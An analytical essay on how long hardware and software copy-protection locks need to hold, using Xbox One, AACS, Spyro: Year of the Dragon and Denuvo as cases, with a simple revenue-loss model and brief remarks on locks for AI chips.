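# The commercial window as a test of success for hardware restrictions, from game consoles to AI chips

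## What it means for a lock to hold long enough

Game consoles, film discs and some graphics cards carry technical restrictions that stop their owners from using them in ways the maker forbids. A console runs only games its maker has approved, and a disc player shows a film without giving out a clean copy. Here, "lock" means any such restriction, whether in a chip or in software. Attackers have eventually broken nearly all the locks on games and films, as the people who build them mostly expected. So makers often consider a lock successful if it held while the product earned most of its money, even if it was broken later. This standard is reasonable for a game whose sales fade within months, but it rests on assumptions about how the money comes in and what a break destroys. Those assumptions need to be stated before anyone applies the standard elsewhere, such as to locks on AI chips.

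### How a lock works

Most locks rely on a check that the device makes before it does anything useful. A console usually checks a digital signature. The maker uses a secret number, the signing key, to compute a short code, the signature, for each approved program. The console holds a matching public key, which can verify these codes but not produce them. If somebody alters the program or writes a new one, the code doesn't match and the console stops.

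An attacker's obvious next move is to tamper with the software that does the checking. Designers guard against this with a chain of trust, in which a small program fixed permanently in the processor checks the next program, which checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system and the game. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), a firmware company's notes on a talk by Tony Chen about Microsoft's Xbox One, describes a strict version of this approach. The console's designers trusted only the main processor. They assumed that an attacker could fake anything that came from the hard disk, the optical drive or the memory chips, and could attach equipment to every pin. Each decryption key was available only at the start-up stage that needed it.

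A disc cannot check anything by itself, so its lock is encryption. Princeton CITP's blog series *AACS* (2007) describes the scheme that protects HD-DVD and Blu-ray discs. Every licensed player contains secret device keys, which unlock a title key on the disc, which in turn unlocks the film. Someone who extracts the device keys from one player can therefore get the title key of any disc that player can play. The licensing authority can respond by blacklisting the player, but Princeton CITP's *Next-Gen DVD Encryption* explains that this protects only discs manufactured afterwards.

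Console makers have a particular reason to care how long a lock holds, because they often sell the console for less than it costs to build and recover the difference from game sales. Pirated games take away that income. Anderson (2020), in *Copyright and DRM*, traces this pricing back to Gillette's razors and blades.

### The owner as attacker

A lock protects a device's maker against its owner, whereas ordinary computer security protects the owner against strangers. The owner has the device at home and can take as long as they like. Schneier (2006), in *Separating Data Ownership and Device Ownership*, compares this to keeping valuables in a safe that belongs to someone untrustworthy, who doesn't know the combination but can carry the safe anywhere and work on it with any tool. Researchers call attacks by someone who controls the device "man-at-the-end" attacks. Basile, De Sutter and colleagues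 (2023), in *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach*, list some of the usual tools, including debuggers, which run a program step by step, and disassemblers, which turn machine code back into readable instructions.

One successful attack can also open every device of the same kind. In what Schneier calls a class break, a single expert finds the method and puts it into software or hardware that others can use. The lock therefore has to withstand the best attacker in the world, whatever the average buyer can do. With films and music, other people don't even need to repeat the attack, because anyone can get a copy once a single unprotected one is on a file-sharing network. Princeton CITP's *DarkNet* (2002), a comment on a paper by four Microsoft researchers, calls this "break once, infringe anywhere."

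Designers mostly talk about delay. *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (2017) ties a protection's effectiveness to its ability to delay attackers until the attack is no longer worthwhile. Basile and colleagues describe the aim similarly, adding that some cryptographic methods offer far stronger guarantees but slow software down by orders of magnitude. In *Keeping the Pirates at Bay* (2001), Dodd, a programmer at the game studio Insomniac, writes that "nothing is uncrackable".

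Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, observed that people had modified every earlier console to run pirated games, while the Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4 had gone almost six years without such a break. TechSpot reports that a researcher demonstrated the first public, reproducible breach of the Xbox One's hardware defences at a conference in 2026, more than a decade after launch. According to 3mdeb, Microsoft had set its security target in money rather than time, aiming to make a hack cost more than the price of ten games, about $600.

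### Windows and breaks

The commercial window is the period after release in which a product earns most of its revenue. For a single game or film, this is the title window, and it lasts weeks or months. In the master's dissertation *Copy Protection of Computer Games*, Hyams (2008) states, without giving a source, that most of a game's sales come in the first six to eight weeks, and concludes that copy protection mainly has to work for that long.

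A whole console or disc format has a platform window, which lasts years because new titles keep arriving. Breaking the platform's lock can expose all of them, including games not yet written. Whether a lock held long enough therefore depends on which window is meant. A console lock that held for a year would comfortably cover the early sales of the launch games but fail for most of the console's life.

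A public break is the first publicly known method that defeats a lock in practice, and the time to break runs from the product's release until that method becomes known. The words "in practice" exclude false alarms. After the studio FTL released *Dungeon Master* for the Atari ST in December 1987, crackers put out several versions that seemed to work but became unstable some minutes into play, because the game repeated its check from half a dozen places, one of them hidden in the graphics file. Maher (2016), in *A Pirate's Life for Me, Part 3*, reports that a full crack took more than a year. Measuring only to the first supposed crack would badly understate how long the lock held.

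The opposite bias favors the maker, because the date a break becomes public is only the latest date on which the lock can have failed. Somebody may have broken it earlier and kept quiet. Under a scheme like AACS, they have good reason to, since the authority can blacklist only the keys it knows attackers have. Princeton CITP worked out that an attacker's best strategy was to hold back a newly cracked player until some time had passed since the last blacklisting, and then use it aggressively.

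The measure excludes leaks of unprotected copies, even if they reduce sales, because nobody has to defeat the lock to make them. An unprotected copy of *Tomb Raider: Anniversary* appeared online a week before the game's official release in 2007, and Hyams suspects that it came from a preview disc sent to a journalist.

### What a break costs

A simple model helps to put very different products on one scale. It is original to this comparison and comes from no published source. Let F(T) be the share of a product's lifetime revenue that the maker has earned before a break at time T, and let d be the share of later revenue that copying then takes away. As a share of lifetime revenue,

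loss = d × (1 − F(T)).

If d = 20% and the break comes when the maker has earned 10% of the revenue, 90% is still to come and the loss is 18% of the total. The loss falls to 10% if the break comes at the halfway point, and to 1% if it comes at the 95% mark. Delaying the break from the 10% mark to the 50% mark therefore saves eight percentage points of revenue, while preventing a break at the 95% mark altogether saves one.

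A maker can therefore sensibly stop paying for protection at some point. *Extended Report on the Obfuscated Integration of Software Protections* (2019) counts a protection as effective when the income it saves covers the cost of deploying it, and notes that delay alone can save enough. Suppose a lock costs 3% of revenue. Delaying the break from the 10% mark to the 50% mark saves more than that, but preventing a break that would have come at the 95% mark saves only 1%.

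The value of d is uncertain because nobody observes the sales that would have happened without copying. The 20% is only an illustration. In pay television, Anderson writes, the main British satellite broadcaster was losing 5% of its revenue to pirate cards by the middle of 1995. With d at 5%, the three losses above shrink to 4.5%, 2.5% and 0.25%. If each player has to spend Microsoft's target of $600 to repeat a hack, few will bother, and d stays low even after the method is public.

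The most similar published model is in Princeton CITP's AACS series. It starts from the "marginal value of protection", which is the revenue a studio would get with an unbreakable lock minus what it would get with a useless one. In the notation above, that is d times lifetime revenue. The value of protecting a disc falls exponentially after release, with a time constant L, and attackers need C days on average to crack a new player. If both sides play optimally, the studio keeps roughly C / (C + L) of the value.

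The simple model gives the same fraction without assuming any strategy. Let the unearned share of revenue at time T be e^(−T/L), and let the break be equally likely on any day, with an average wait of C. The unearned share at the moment of the break then averages L / (C + L), so F(T) averages C / (C + L). If C is four weeks and L is sixteen weeks, F(T) averages one fifth. The other four fifths of revenue are exposed, so at d = 20% the expected loss is 16% of revenue.

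### Why a late break is cheap, when it is

The formula makes late breaks cheap because of three assumptions, and each of them can fail.

A lock that holds for a limited time is enough only if the value it protects falls over that time. New games and films sell quickly and then fade, so a lock that only delays piracy is still useful. Pay television is different, because subscribers go on paying every month and a break does harm whenever it comes. Anderson describes pirates in the 1990s cloning each new generation of subscriber cards within months, while the operators did not want to issue new cards more than once a year.

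A break also has to lose only part of what remains, so that d stays well below 100%. In practice many people still buy a film they could have for nothing, although the argument about a single uncontained copy suggests they would have little reason to. The makers of mass-market business software largely gave up on technical protection after the late 1980s, partly, according to Anderson, because people who liked a pirated program often went on to buy it or got their employer to. A lock can even have negative value. The AACS series reports that its writers could not play their own HD-DVDs on their own computers, because the scheme's rules did not accept the video cards. The formula leaves out losses of this kind, which begin on the day of release.

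Finally, the break must not reduce what the maker has already earned. A leaked device key may open every disc on the shelf, but the studio keeps the money from games it has already sold. The stored-value card, one of Schneier's examples, is different because the balance sits on the card itself. An owner who breaks the card can add money to it, and so can everyone else who holds a card of the same type. The issuer's exposure grows with the number of cards in circulation, so a late break can be worse than an early one. A lock on an AI chip may be more like the card than the game, since chips sold years earlier keep computing.

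### Windows named before release and windows chosen afterwards

If makers can choose the commercial window after a lock is broken, they can claim that any lock that held for a while held long enough. A maker whose lock lasted five weeks can point to the importance of the first month, and one whose lock lasted a year can say that sales were nearly over by then.

Much of the testimony about successful locks is weak evidence because it was given after the outcome was known. Doug Bell, who developed *Dungeon Master* and the software part of its protection, wrote that he had known the lock would break eventually and that the damage would be smaller the longer it held. This states the window standard clearly, but he wrote it about twenty years after the game came out. Anderson also knew the outcome when he remarked that the scrambling used in early satellite television "lasted (just) long enough".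 Dodd reports an aim of delaying the pirates for as long as possible, but the two-month sales figure that makes the delay look sufficient appears in an article written after the crack.

Later events could more easily have proved the AACS forecast wrong. In January 2007, when the formats were still new, Princeton CITP guessed that C would be measured in weeks and L in months, and called that bad news for AACS. Hyams also gives a number, but for games in general rather than for a particular lock.

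A window chosen in hindsight can still be useful, because makers seldom publish a target in advance and a test that accepted only published targets would cover very few cases. It helps to set the window by a rule that ignores when the lock was broken. One can take "most of its revenue" to mean more than half, find the date on which sales passed that mark, and only then look up the date of the break. A lock broken after that date has outlasted its window, but only a document from before release can show that its maker planned this. *Dungeon Master* would probably pass, but Maher gives no dated sales figures, only the judgement that after more than a year the sales window for any computer game "must be closing anyway".

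## Spyro: Year of the Dragon and the first two months of sales

*Spyro: Year of the Dragon*, a game for Sony's first PlayStation console, went on sale in the United States on October 10, 2000. Crackers had broken the protection on its predecessor, *Spyro 2: Ripto's Rage*, in a little over a week. The studio, Insomniac, added a second layer of protection to the new game, and a working crack took more than two months to appear. Dodd, the programmer who built that layer, called the effort largely successful because, he said, most games make 30% to 50% of their total sales in the first two months. Insomniac had assumed from the start that crackers would break the protection, and aimed only to delay them.

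### A disc check and something to guard it

The PlayStation's drive accepted a game only if the innermost track of the disc had a slight wobble, which Sony's pressing plants added and home CD burners could not reproduce. Many owners got around this with a modchip, a small board soldered into the console that imitated the signal from the wobble. Game makers responded by adding further disc checks to their games. To run a copy of one of these games, a cracker had to change its program to skip the check, and could then publish the change as a patch for others.

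Lawson (2007), who co-designed Blu-ray's protection, describes copy protection in the talk *Copy Protection Wars* as exploiting an asymmetry, something the maker can do more easily than the copier. A disc check relies on the difference between what a pressing plant and a home burner can produce. But the check is itself code, and that difference stops mattering once somebody can edit the code. Software offers other asymmetries. Running a program is easier than understanding it, and planting checks throughout a program is easier than finding them all.

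Insomniac's second layer of protection used checksums. A checksum is a number computed from a block of data, and it almost always changes if the data changes. While the game ran, it kept calculating checksums of its own code in memory. Dodd calls this crack protection, as distinct from the copy protection that looks for an original disc. The checks were quick and didn't need to read the disc, so the studio could put them anywhere in the game.

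A single checksum is easy to defeat. If it is 16 bits long, a cracker who changes the code can adjust 16 other bits to restore the correct value. Insomniac therefore ran several checksums over the same code, each with a different starting point and step size, so that correcting one would make another wrong. The studio also used the same technique itself, adding filler bits to make a checksum come out to a value chosen in advance, so that it could store that value inside the code the checksum covered.

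The protection depended on hiding the checksums. Checksums of this type are linear, so a cracker who had located every one could have calculated a set of changes that satisfied them all. Insomniac repeated the checking code throughout the game, varied it slightly to defeat a search for a single pattern, and scrambled the program on the disc. A debugger could also cause a check to fail, because debuggers usually stop a program by writing a marker into it, which changed the checksum.

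### Making a failed crack look finished

A game that halts as soon as it detects a change shows the cracker where to look. In *Delayed and Controlled Failures in Tamper-Resistant Software*, Tan, Chen and Jakubowski (2006) observe that many successful attacks on commercial protection began with such a crude response. They recommend a long delay between detection and failure. If a bad change takes a day to cause a failure, the attacker can test only one change a day, much as a login screen slows guessing by pausing after each wrong password.

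The interval in *Year of the Dragon* came from the rules of the game. Players collect eggs and gems, which open later levels. In an altered copy, the protection quietly removed eggs and gems, mostly from levels other than the one being played, until the player could go no further. It also caused odd crashes and, in the European version, switched languages at random. When one check detected a change, it corrupted shared data so that every later check also failed, which made the original trigger hard to find.

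According to Dodd, the studio was betting that crackers don't play the games they crack for long. It expected them to remove the protection they knew about, see the game run, and release the patch. Several groups or individuals apparently did, since faulty patches circulated before the real one. People who had only looked at the opening levels insisted that these patches worked. Others couldn't tell whether the patch was faulty, they had applied it wrongly, or the disc had burned badly. The confusion added to the delay, because crackers don't work on a game they think has already been cracked.

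In an invented example, a crack takes twenty attempts, with a day's work on each. If failures show immediately, the job takes 20 days. If each failure takes two more days of play to notice, it takes 60. The delay adds less time if several people test in parallel. Long delays are also hard to create automatically. Tan and colleagues built a tool that inserted delayed failures into a chess program, but the delays lasted only seconds. Insomniac could create longer delays because it knew what a player would need several levels later.

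Dodd concedes that too much of *Year of the Dragon* was playable with an incomplete crack, a drawback of making cracked copies fail slowly. An incomplete crack was enough for someone who only wanted to try the first levels, so the two months before the public break somewhat overstate how long the lock kept people from playing for free.

### How the lock finally failed

A group called Paradox released the working patch and thanked the "Sony coders" for such interesting protection. Dodd was not certain how the patch worked but had a likely explanation. The disc check needed the drive to itself for about ten seconds, too long to wait whenever a level loaded, so the game ran it only once, at start-up. The crackers probably removed the few checksums that came before the check, skipped it, and restored the program in memory to its original state so that every later checksum would pass. If this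 is right, the crackers never had to defeat most of the second layer.

Paradox's thanks also complicate the idea of deterrence. Lawson counts a seller as the winner when copying costs more than it brings in, and adds that almost no system meets this test. But for hobbyists, part of the reward is the challenge and the prestige of being first. Dodd noticed that both grow the longer a game stays uncracked, so a lock that holds longer attracts more effort.

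### What the delay was worth

The 50% figure may overstate how much of a game's lifetime sales come in its first two months. It is based on *Spyro 2*, which came out in November 1999 and made about half its sales up to December 2000 in its first two months. That total covers only about thirteen months, and if the game later sold another quarter as many copies, the true share was 40%. The 30% figure is for games released in the middle of the year, such as *Syphon Filter*, whose first two months don't include Christmas. If these are shares of copies sold, they understate the share of revenue earned early, because games get cheaper with age.

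*Year of the Dragon* had made at most about half of its sales when the crack appeared, and quite possibly far fewer.

The loss model from the previous section, in which copying takes a share d of the revenue remaining after a break, still gives a value for the delay. The table takes "a little over a week" as nine days, assumes steady sales over the first 60 days, and sets d at an illustrative 20%. It treats shares of sales as shares of revenue.

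| | 30% of sales in two months | 50% of sales in two months |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the break comes after nine days | 19.1% | 18.5% |
| Loss if the break comes after two months | 14.0% | 10.0% |
| Saved by the delay | 5.1 points | 8.5 points |

The savings depend little on the assumption of steady sales. If sales instead fall exponentially from the first day, the savings are 5.0 and 8.0 points. The value of d has a much larger effect, and when d is 5%, the delay saves only 1.3 to 2.1% of lifetime revenue.

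The game came out in Europe a month after its American release, and the patch for the European version came a month after the American patch, so the protection on each version lasted about the same time from its own release. During the first month of European sales, pirates had no working copy of either version.

The protection took one programmer three to four weeks, slightly less than 2% of the programmer time budgeted for the game. Dodd had also spent some time over the previous six months thinking about methods. Preparing a disc took about three hours instead of two. Only Dodd could debug a protected version. Testers had to visit every place that could set off the protection, wait for the required time and check that nothing had happened.

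Dodd doesn't give a cost for this extra work, but the cost would have to be very large to change the result. Suppose everything cost $50,000 and the publisher and studio together earned $20 a copy. They would need 2,500 extra sales to break even. The game eventually sold more than three million copies, and on the lower sales share, about 765,000 of those were sold between day nine and the end of the second month. The protection would have paid for itself if it prevented the loss of one in every 300 of those sales.

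False alarms could have changed the result much more easily. The protection imitated bugs, so a mistake in it would have spoiled the game for people who had paid. Jakubowski, Saw and Venkatesan (2009) note in *Tamper-Tolerant Software* that crashes and gradual failures of this kind have caused trouble for developers and users when ordinary bugs set them off. With d at 5% and the lower sales share, refunds to 1.3% of buyers would cancel the saving. False alarms were Insomniac's biggest worry, and the studio kept a switch that could leave the protection out of the finished game.

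### How far to trust the account

The delay is fairly believable, because the release of a working patch was a public event and the design explains why so many earlier patches failed. The second layer's share of the delay is harder to establish, because the comparison is between two games released a year apart and no version of *Year of the Dragon* had copy protection alone. The crackers may have been busier in 2000, or different people may have done the work. Dodd describes crackers as working through a queue of games and putting off the harder ones until they have time. If so, they may have spent part of the two months on other games, and the time to break a game depends on their workload as well as the strength of its protection.

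Dodd's account contains almost no evidence about whether the delay led to extra sales. Dodd writes that the months without pirated copies "must have reduced" the impact of piracy, but also calls such effects extremely difficult to measure. Dodd's evidence is talk on the copying forums, where *Year of the Dragon* was the most discussed game until the crack came out. That shows that people wanted a free copy, but not how many of them bought the game when they couldn't get one.

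Dodd observed that many people pirated games out of habit and played for a few minutes before moving on, and they would probably never have paid. But Dodd expects that a wait of two to three months would push a lot of pirates into buying at least their favorite games. That seems plausible to me only as a guess about the keenest players, and the article has no sales data to test it.

Dodd was also judging Dodd's own work. Game Developer (2001), the magazine that first printed the article, called the two months quite an accomplishment for a game sold on CD. The editor's opinion is useful on how hard such a delay was to achieve at the time, but the editor was introducing Dodd's article and had no separate evidence on sales. Estimating the effect of a crack on revenue requires comparing many games cracked at different times, such as the later computer games that used Denuvo.

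### What carries over to hardware

The extra weeks came from software protection added on top of a disc check, after modchips had already defeated the console's hardware lock. The case therefore provides little evidence of how long a lock in a chip would last. Some of its design lessons apply to both software and hardware. Anyone who can change the system briefly and then restore it may get past a check that runs only at start-up, and hardware designers also have to weigh repeated checks against speed.

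Delayed failure could also work in a chip's firmware, since it slows down each cracking attempt in the same way. It would fool fewer people, though, because someone who unlocks a processor to use it will run real work on it and compare the results, whereas Spyro's developers bet that crackers would not play *Year of the Dragon* for long. False alarms would also be more serious if the device silently gave wrong answers to a paying customer.

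Hardware can avoid one weakness of the game's protection. The game contained everything needed to calculate its own checksums, so a cracker with a copy had all the necessary information. A console can instead check digital signatures, which require a signing key that the maker keeps.

Protection is harder to renew in hardware than in games. Dodd considers novelty a great advantage and thinks even a new implementation of an old method gains some time. A studio can use new protection in every title, but a device's maker can't change the circuits in units it has already sold. A two-month delay would also matter much less for hardware, since it is under 3% of the platform window of a console sold for six years.

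## Denuvo and the first twelve weeks of a computer game

Denuvo is a protection service for PC games that many large publishers have bought since 2014. It is a better test of the window standard than *Year of the Dragon* because crackers broke the same kind of lock on dozens of games at very different times after release. The economist William Volckmann used those differences to estimate that a crack costs about a fifth of revenue if it comes in the first week, and almost nothing if it comes after the twelfth. Denuvo's makers had been describing success in much the same way for years. But in 2026, pirates began playing some protected games on release day or earlier, which removes the delay that the argument depends on.

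### A lock around another lock

Most PC games already carry a lock from the online shop that sells them. Steam, for example, checks that the player's account owns the game. Denuvo makes that check harder to defeat. *Game Piracy Isn't Dead, But It Is On Life Support* (Futter, 2016) dates Denuvo's first deal to 2014, when the publisher EA used it on *FIFA 15*. Thomas Goebl, Denuvo's director of sales and marketing, told Futter that crackers can get past a shop's lock either by cutting the check out of the program or by leaving the program alone and imitating the shop so that the check passes. Denuvo tries to block both methods.

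Goebl compared the protection to an onion. The outer layers make the program file hard to analyse and stop a cracker from attaching a debugger. Further in, Denuvo hides the important operations, for example by translating pieces of the game into instructions for an invented processor. A cracker has to work out how that processor operates before the code makes sense. Checksums, the method Insomniac used, detect later changes. Denuvo also randomises parts of the protection, so a cracker who has finished one game still has work to do on the next. When *Dragon Age: Inquisition* received new content, its crackers lost weeks because they had to start again.

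The first crack of that game took five weeks and ran only on Windows 7 with certain Intel processors. A version for all Windows computers took ten months and came from a different group. Other early cracks had faults similar to those in the bad *Spyro* patches. Pirated copies of *Metal Gear Solid V* crashed after the prologue unless the player copied in someone else's saved game, and a cracked *Mad Max* shut down when the player opened the small map.

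### A promise without a number, then a number

"Our goal is to secure the initial sales window," Goebl told Futter in January 2016, adding that every game would eventually be cracked. This is better evidence than Dodd's article about *Spyro*, which came out after the crack, because Denuvo conceded eventual defeat while *Just Cause 3* was still uncracked after six weeks on sale.

But Goebl also used the phrase "the first weeks", which is too vague to check. Later that year crackers broke *Rise of the Tomb Raider* after 193 days and the smaller game *Inside* after six weeks. In MCV's *Denuvo on fighting the war against piracy*, Goebl again described the aim as preventing early cracks, and both results can be made to fit that description. When the publisher of *Doom* removed Denuvo from the game, Denuvo's Robert Hernandez said in Kotaku's *Denuvo Says Doom Dropped Their Anti-Piracy Tech* that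 the protection had succeeded by holding for nearly four months.

Crackers then got faster. In mid-2017 Denuvo's managing director, Reinhard Blaukovitsch, told PCGamesInsider.biz that more than 40% of the games protected since the previous November were still uncracked. By late 2018 several games were being cracked within days. According to TorrentFreak, *Soulcalibur VI* and *Football Manager 2019* were each cracked in four days, *Dragon Quest XI* in 13 days, and *Mega Man 11* in just over a month.

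Irdeto, a security company that had bought Denuvo earlier in 2018, announced that up to 80% of a major game's sales come in the first 14 days, and half of those in the first four days. Blaukovitsch warned publishers about losses within this "14-day window". Irdeto later stressed the first day, and even the first hour. TorrentFreak pointed out that four days was about as long as Denuvo could still be relied on to protect a game.

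So the stated window shrank as the protection got weaker. The 14-day figure could still be right, since big games do sell quickly, but a seller's figure that follows the product's performance so closely is a weak test. Irdeto's estimate of the harm is worse, because it assumes that every downloader would otherwise have paid full price. Irdeto counted 355,664 downloads of an unprotected sports game in two weeks and put the potential loss at $21,336,283, which is exactly $59.99 per download.

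### What Volckmann measured

Volckmann's paper, *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, appeared online in 2024 in the journal *Entertainment Computing*. It covers 86 games with Denuvo that came out on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Few publishers release sales figures, so Volckmann used substitutes for them, which KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* describes as the number of new Steam reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of active players.

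Sales of nearly every game fall from week to week, so a drop after a crack does not by itself prove that the crack reduced sales. Volckmann estimated what a cracked game would have sold without the crack by comparing it with similar games that were still uncracked at the same age. This works only if the timing of cracks is close to random. If crackers always went for the biggest hits first, the comparison would mix the effect of piracy with the effect of being a hit.

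Volckmann looked for factors that predicted an early crack. Neither price nor user ratings did, according to heise online's *Games*, and TechSpot reports the same for popularity, genre and gameplay. As long as some cracking group was interested in a game, the date of the crack seemed to depend on luck.

The main result is that revenue is about 19% lower in each week that a crack is available. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) puts the loss at about 20% of a game's lifetime revenue if a crack appears in the first week, 5% if it appears after six weeks and nearly zero after twelve.

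Press accounts also mention a mean of 15% and a median of 20%, but they disagree about what these figures measure. According to heise online, they are the revenue that cracked games lose in their first twelve weeks. TechSpot reports the 15% as the average share of revenue that Denuvo protected across the whole sample, which fits the other results better. KitGuru says that Denuvo usually survived the first twelve weeks, so more than half the games would have saved the full 20%, making that the median. Games cracked sooner would have saved less, lowering the mean to 15%. If that is right, a publisher loses 20% of its revenue in those weeks to an immediate crack and could expect to save 15% by buying Denuvo, before paying for it.

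### The sales curve behind the estimate

These figures fit the loss model from the start of this comparison, with d, the share of later revenue lost to copying, at about 19%. If a crack at six weeks costs 5% of revenue, then about 26% of the revenue was still to come. If sales fall exponentially, the time constant is about four and a half weeks, half the revenue arrives in the first 22 days, and 7% is left after twelve weeks. A crack at that point would cost 1.3%, which agrees with "nearly zero". This curve is reconstructed from the reported losses; Volckmann did not publish it.

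On Volckmann's curve, a game earns about 36% of its revenue in the first two weeks, less than half of Irdeto's "up to 80%". Irdeto's figure may hold for some very large releases, but it doesn't fit the typical game in Volckmann's sample. The curve is also much steeper than Dodd's estimate for PlayStation games. It puts about 85% of revenue in the first two months, compared with Dodd's 30% to 50% of sales. Some of that gap may be real, since the two estimates are twenty years apart and the way games are sold has changed, and some may come from using reviews as a proxy for sales.

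### How much weight the 20% can carry

The study's best-known figure, its estimate of the loss from an early crack, is also its least reliable. In the forum thread *But removing Denuvo DRM after 12 weeks*, a pseudonymous commenter who had read the paper counted only 18 games that were cracked within two weeks, and objected that the losses for the shortest times come from extending a fitted curve. This is one reader's count, and the comment is not entirely consistent. But the worry is reasonable because early cracks were rare, so a few unusual games among the 18 could change the estimate considerably. The figures for six and twelve weeks should be more reliable, since they depend mostly on how quickly sales fade, and every game in the sample provides evidence of that.

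Using reviews to estimate sales is an obvious weakness, and the paper concedes that publishers' real sales data are mostly unavailable. By the commenter's account, it also acknowledges that counting new reviews overstates the fall in revenue. If this means the fall caused by a crack, then 19% is too high. If it means the ordinary decline as a game ages, perhaps because the keenest players both buy and review early, then more revenue arrives late than the study estimates, and twelve weeks is too short a window. Discounts have the opposite effect, making late sales look more valuable than they are, because a copy sold at half price can produce as many reviews as one sold at full price.

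The assumption of random timing is plausible but hard to prove with 86 games, because a sample of that size could fail to reveal a real predictor. The qualification about crackers' interest matters a lot, because that interest is probably related to demand. The comparison with uncracked games understates the damage if crackers tend to choose games that would have held up well, and overstates it if they chase heavily publicized games with a short life.

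The estimate also leaves out everyone who refuses to buy a game because it has Denuvo. Every game in the sample had Denuvo, so the study compares cracked games with uncracked ones and doesn't measure how games sell without it. Some customers do refuse, though nobody seems to know how many. RSM's *Studie* refers to research at the Rotterdam School of Management suggesting that players rate games with Denuvo lower than games without. Roughly, an average saving of 15% would outweigh the loss of one buyer in ten but not one in five.

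None of this overturns the general pattern. A loss of 10% to 20% from an immediate crack is believable, but there isn't good reason to treat 20% as a measured constant.

### Why publishers take the lock off

Volckmann concluded that publishers have little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months. Publishers' own behaviour is a useful check on this, because they have the sales figures that Volckmann lacked. Many do remove Denuvo after launch, including Ubisoft, EA and Square Enix according to TechSpot, but they wait longer than Volckmann advises. KitGuru puts the usual delay at around a year, and InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026) gives half a year for Square Enix.

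The slower schedule can be consistent with the same sales curve. For a hypothetical game that earns $50 million, with 7% of revenue left after twelve weeks and 19% of that at risk, removing a working lock at that point would give up around $650,000. After half a year, the amount at risk would be about $30,000. A loss that is "nearly zero" as a percentage of revenue can still exceed the price of a few more months of protection, so a publisher might sensibly wait. The contract price would show whether waiting is worthwhile, but publishers and Denuvo keep it private.

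A removal is weaker evidence about the window if something else prompted it. InternetUA attributes Square Enix's practice to licence fees. Hernandez mentioned publishers who want to sell in shops that accept only unprotected games. Publishers may also be responding to customer complaints, particularly that Denuvo slows games down. Denuvo's Ullmann disputed this in an interview that 80 Level quotes, saying that the company protects 60 to 70 games a year and that at most a handful suffered a real loss of performance. Even if that is accurate, a publisher might remove Denuvo to please customers who believe otherwise.

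Removal after a crack is especially weak evidence. *Doom* had already been cracked when its publisher removed Denuvo, so the software was annoying paying customers while preventing hardly any piracy. Hernandez denied a rumour that publishers get refunds for games that are cracked quickly, which would have given them another motive to remove it. The most informative cases would be games whose publishers removed Denuvo before it was cracked, on a schedule set before release, but none of the reports identifies one.

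Some publishers also keep Denuvo in a game far longer than any sales window could justify. Square Enix removed it from *Just Cause 3* in December 2025, ten years after the game came out, according to DSOGaming. The company probably hadn't got round to it sooner because removal means building and testing a new version of an old game, not because it thought sales still needed protecting. The removal dates therefore support the claim that protection loses most of its value within a year, but they are too scattered to show whether this takes twelve weeks or twenty-six.

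### Cracks on release day

Denuvo held up well in the years after 2022, when Volckmann's sample ends. Outlook Respawn says that a crack within weeks of launch had become unheard of. McNally (2026), in *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks*, recalls a long period in which Denuvo was the only way to keep a big PC release off piracy sites. A publisher who bought it then could expect a game to get through its whole commercial window without being cracked.

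Two things changed this. The first was a single cracker, known as voices38, who began defeating recent versions of Denuvo in late 2025. PlayGround.ru's *Статистика* counts 33 Denuvo games between October 14, 2025 and August 4, 2026, and gives an average "cracking time" of nine to ten days. Dividing the 294 days in that period by 33 gives about nine, so the figure is apparently the average gap between one crack and the next, not the time from a game's release to its crack. Many of the games were already old when they were cracked. The six cracked in quick succession in early September 2026 included *Mortal Kombat 1*, from 2023, and *Metal Gear Solid V*, which had been on sale since before Futter's article. Capcom's *Pragmata*, a new release, was cracked after about a month.

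The second change was an attack using a hypervisor, a program that runs underneath the operating system, normally so that one computer can act as several. A hypervisor can control what information the software above it receives about the machine. A group called DenuvOwO used one to make Denuvo's checks pass without removing them. TechSpot reports that *Resident Evil Requiem* and *Crimson Desert* were bypassed this way within hours, and that the group was releasing tens of bypasses a day. DSOGaming found that a pirated copy of *Pragmata* was playable the day before the game went on sale. According to Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked, company promises countermeasures against new DRM bypasses*, pirated versions on release day were normal by April.

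The bypass is a public break in the sense used here because it let people play without paying, which is what matters to the publisher. A reader of GamingOnLinux's *Denuvo DRM reportedly fully cracked open* (2026) made the technically fair objection that the group had only found a workaround, and one that makes users switch off important security features in Windows.

The inconvenience belongs in d instead. Some would-be pirates won't weaken their computer's security for a game, so a bypass probably reduces sales less than a clean crack does. Nobody has published an estimate of the difference. If a bypass on day one costs half as much as a clean crack, 9.5% of revenue rather than 19%, until a full crack arrives after 30 days, the total loss on the curve above is about 13%. A bypass on day one with no inconvenience would cost the full 19%, and a crack at 30 days with no earlier bypass would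 cost about 7%.

The table applies the same typical curve to all games with reported dates, so the last column is only a rough guide. The selection favours famous titles and surprising results because it includes only games that journalists found worth mentioning.

| Game | Time to break | Revenue still to come |
|---|---|---|
| *Dragon Age: Inquisition* (2014) | five weeks, on some computers | about a third |
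| *Rise of the Tomb Raider* (2016) | 193 days | under 1% |
| *Inside* (2016) | six weeks | about a quarter |
| *Doom* (2016) | nearly four months | about 2% |
| *Dragon Quest XI* (2018) | 13 days | about two thirds |
| *Soulcalibur VI* and *Football Manager 2019* (2018) | four days | nearly 90% |
| *Mega Man 11* (2018) | just over a month | under 40% |
| *Pragmata* (2026), bypass | one day before release | all of it |
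| *Pragmata* (2026), full crack | about a month | under 40% |

### What the makers say now

Irdeto's *A full-funnel strategy for a successful PC launch*, a sales document last modified in May 2026, still calls protecting the launch window "critical". It describes work for an unnamed Asian publisher and reports no measurable effect on performance and a 24% fall in negative sentiment. It gives no sales figures and, strangely for an advertisement for copy protection, doesn't mention how long the game went uncracked. Much of it concerns leaks before release and managing complaints.

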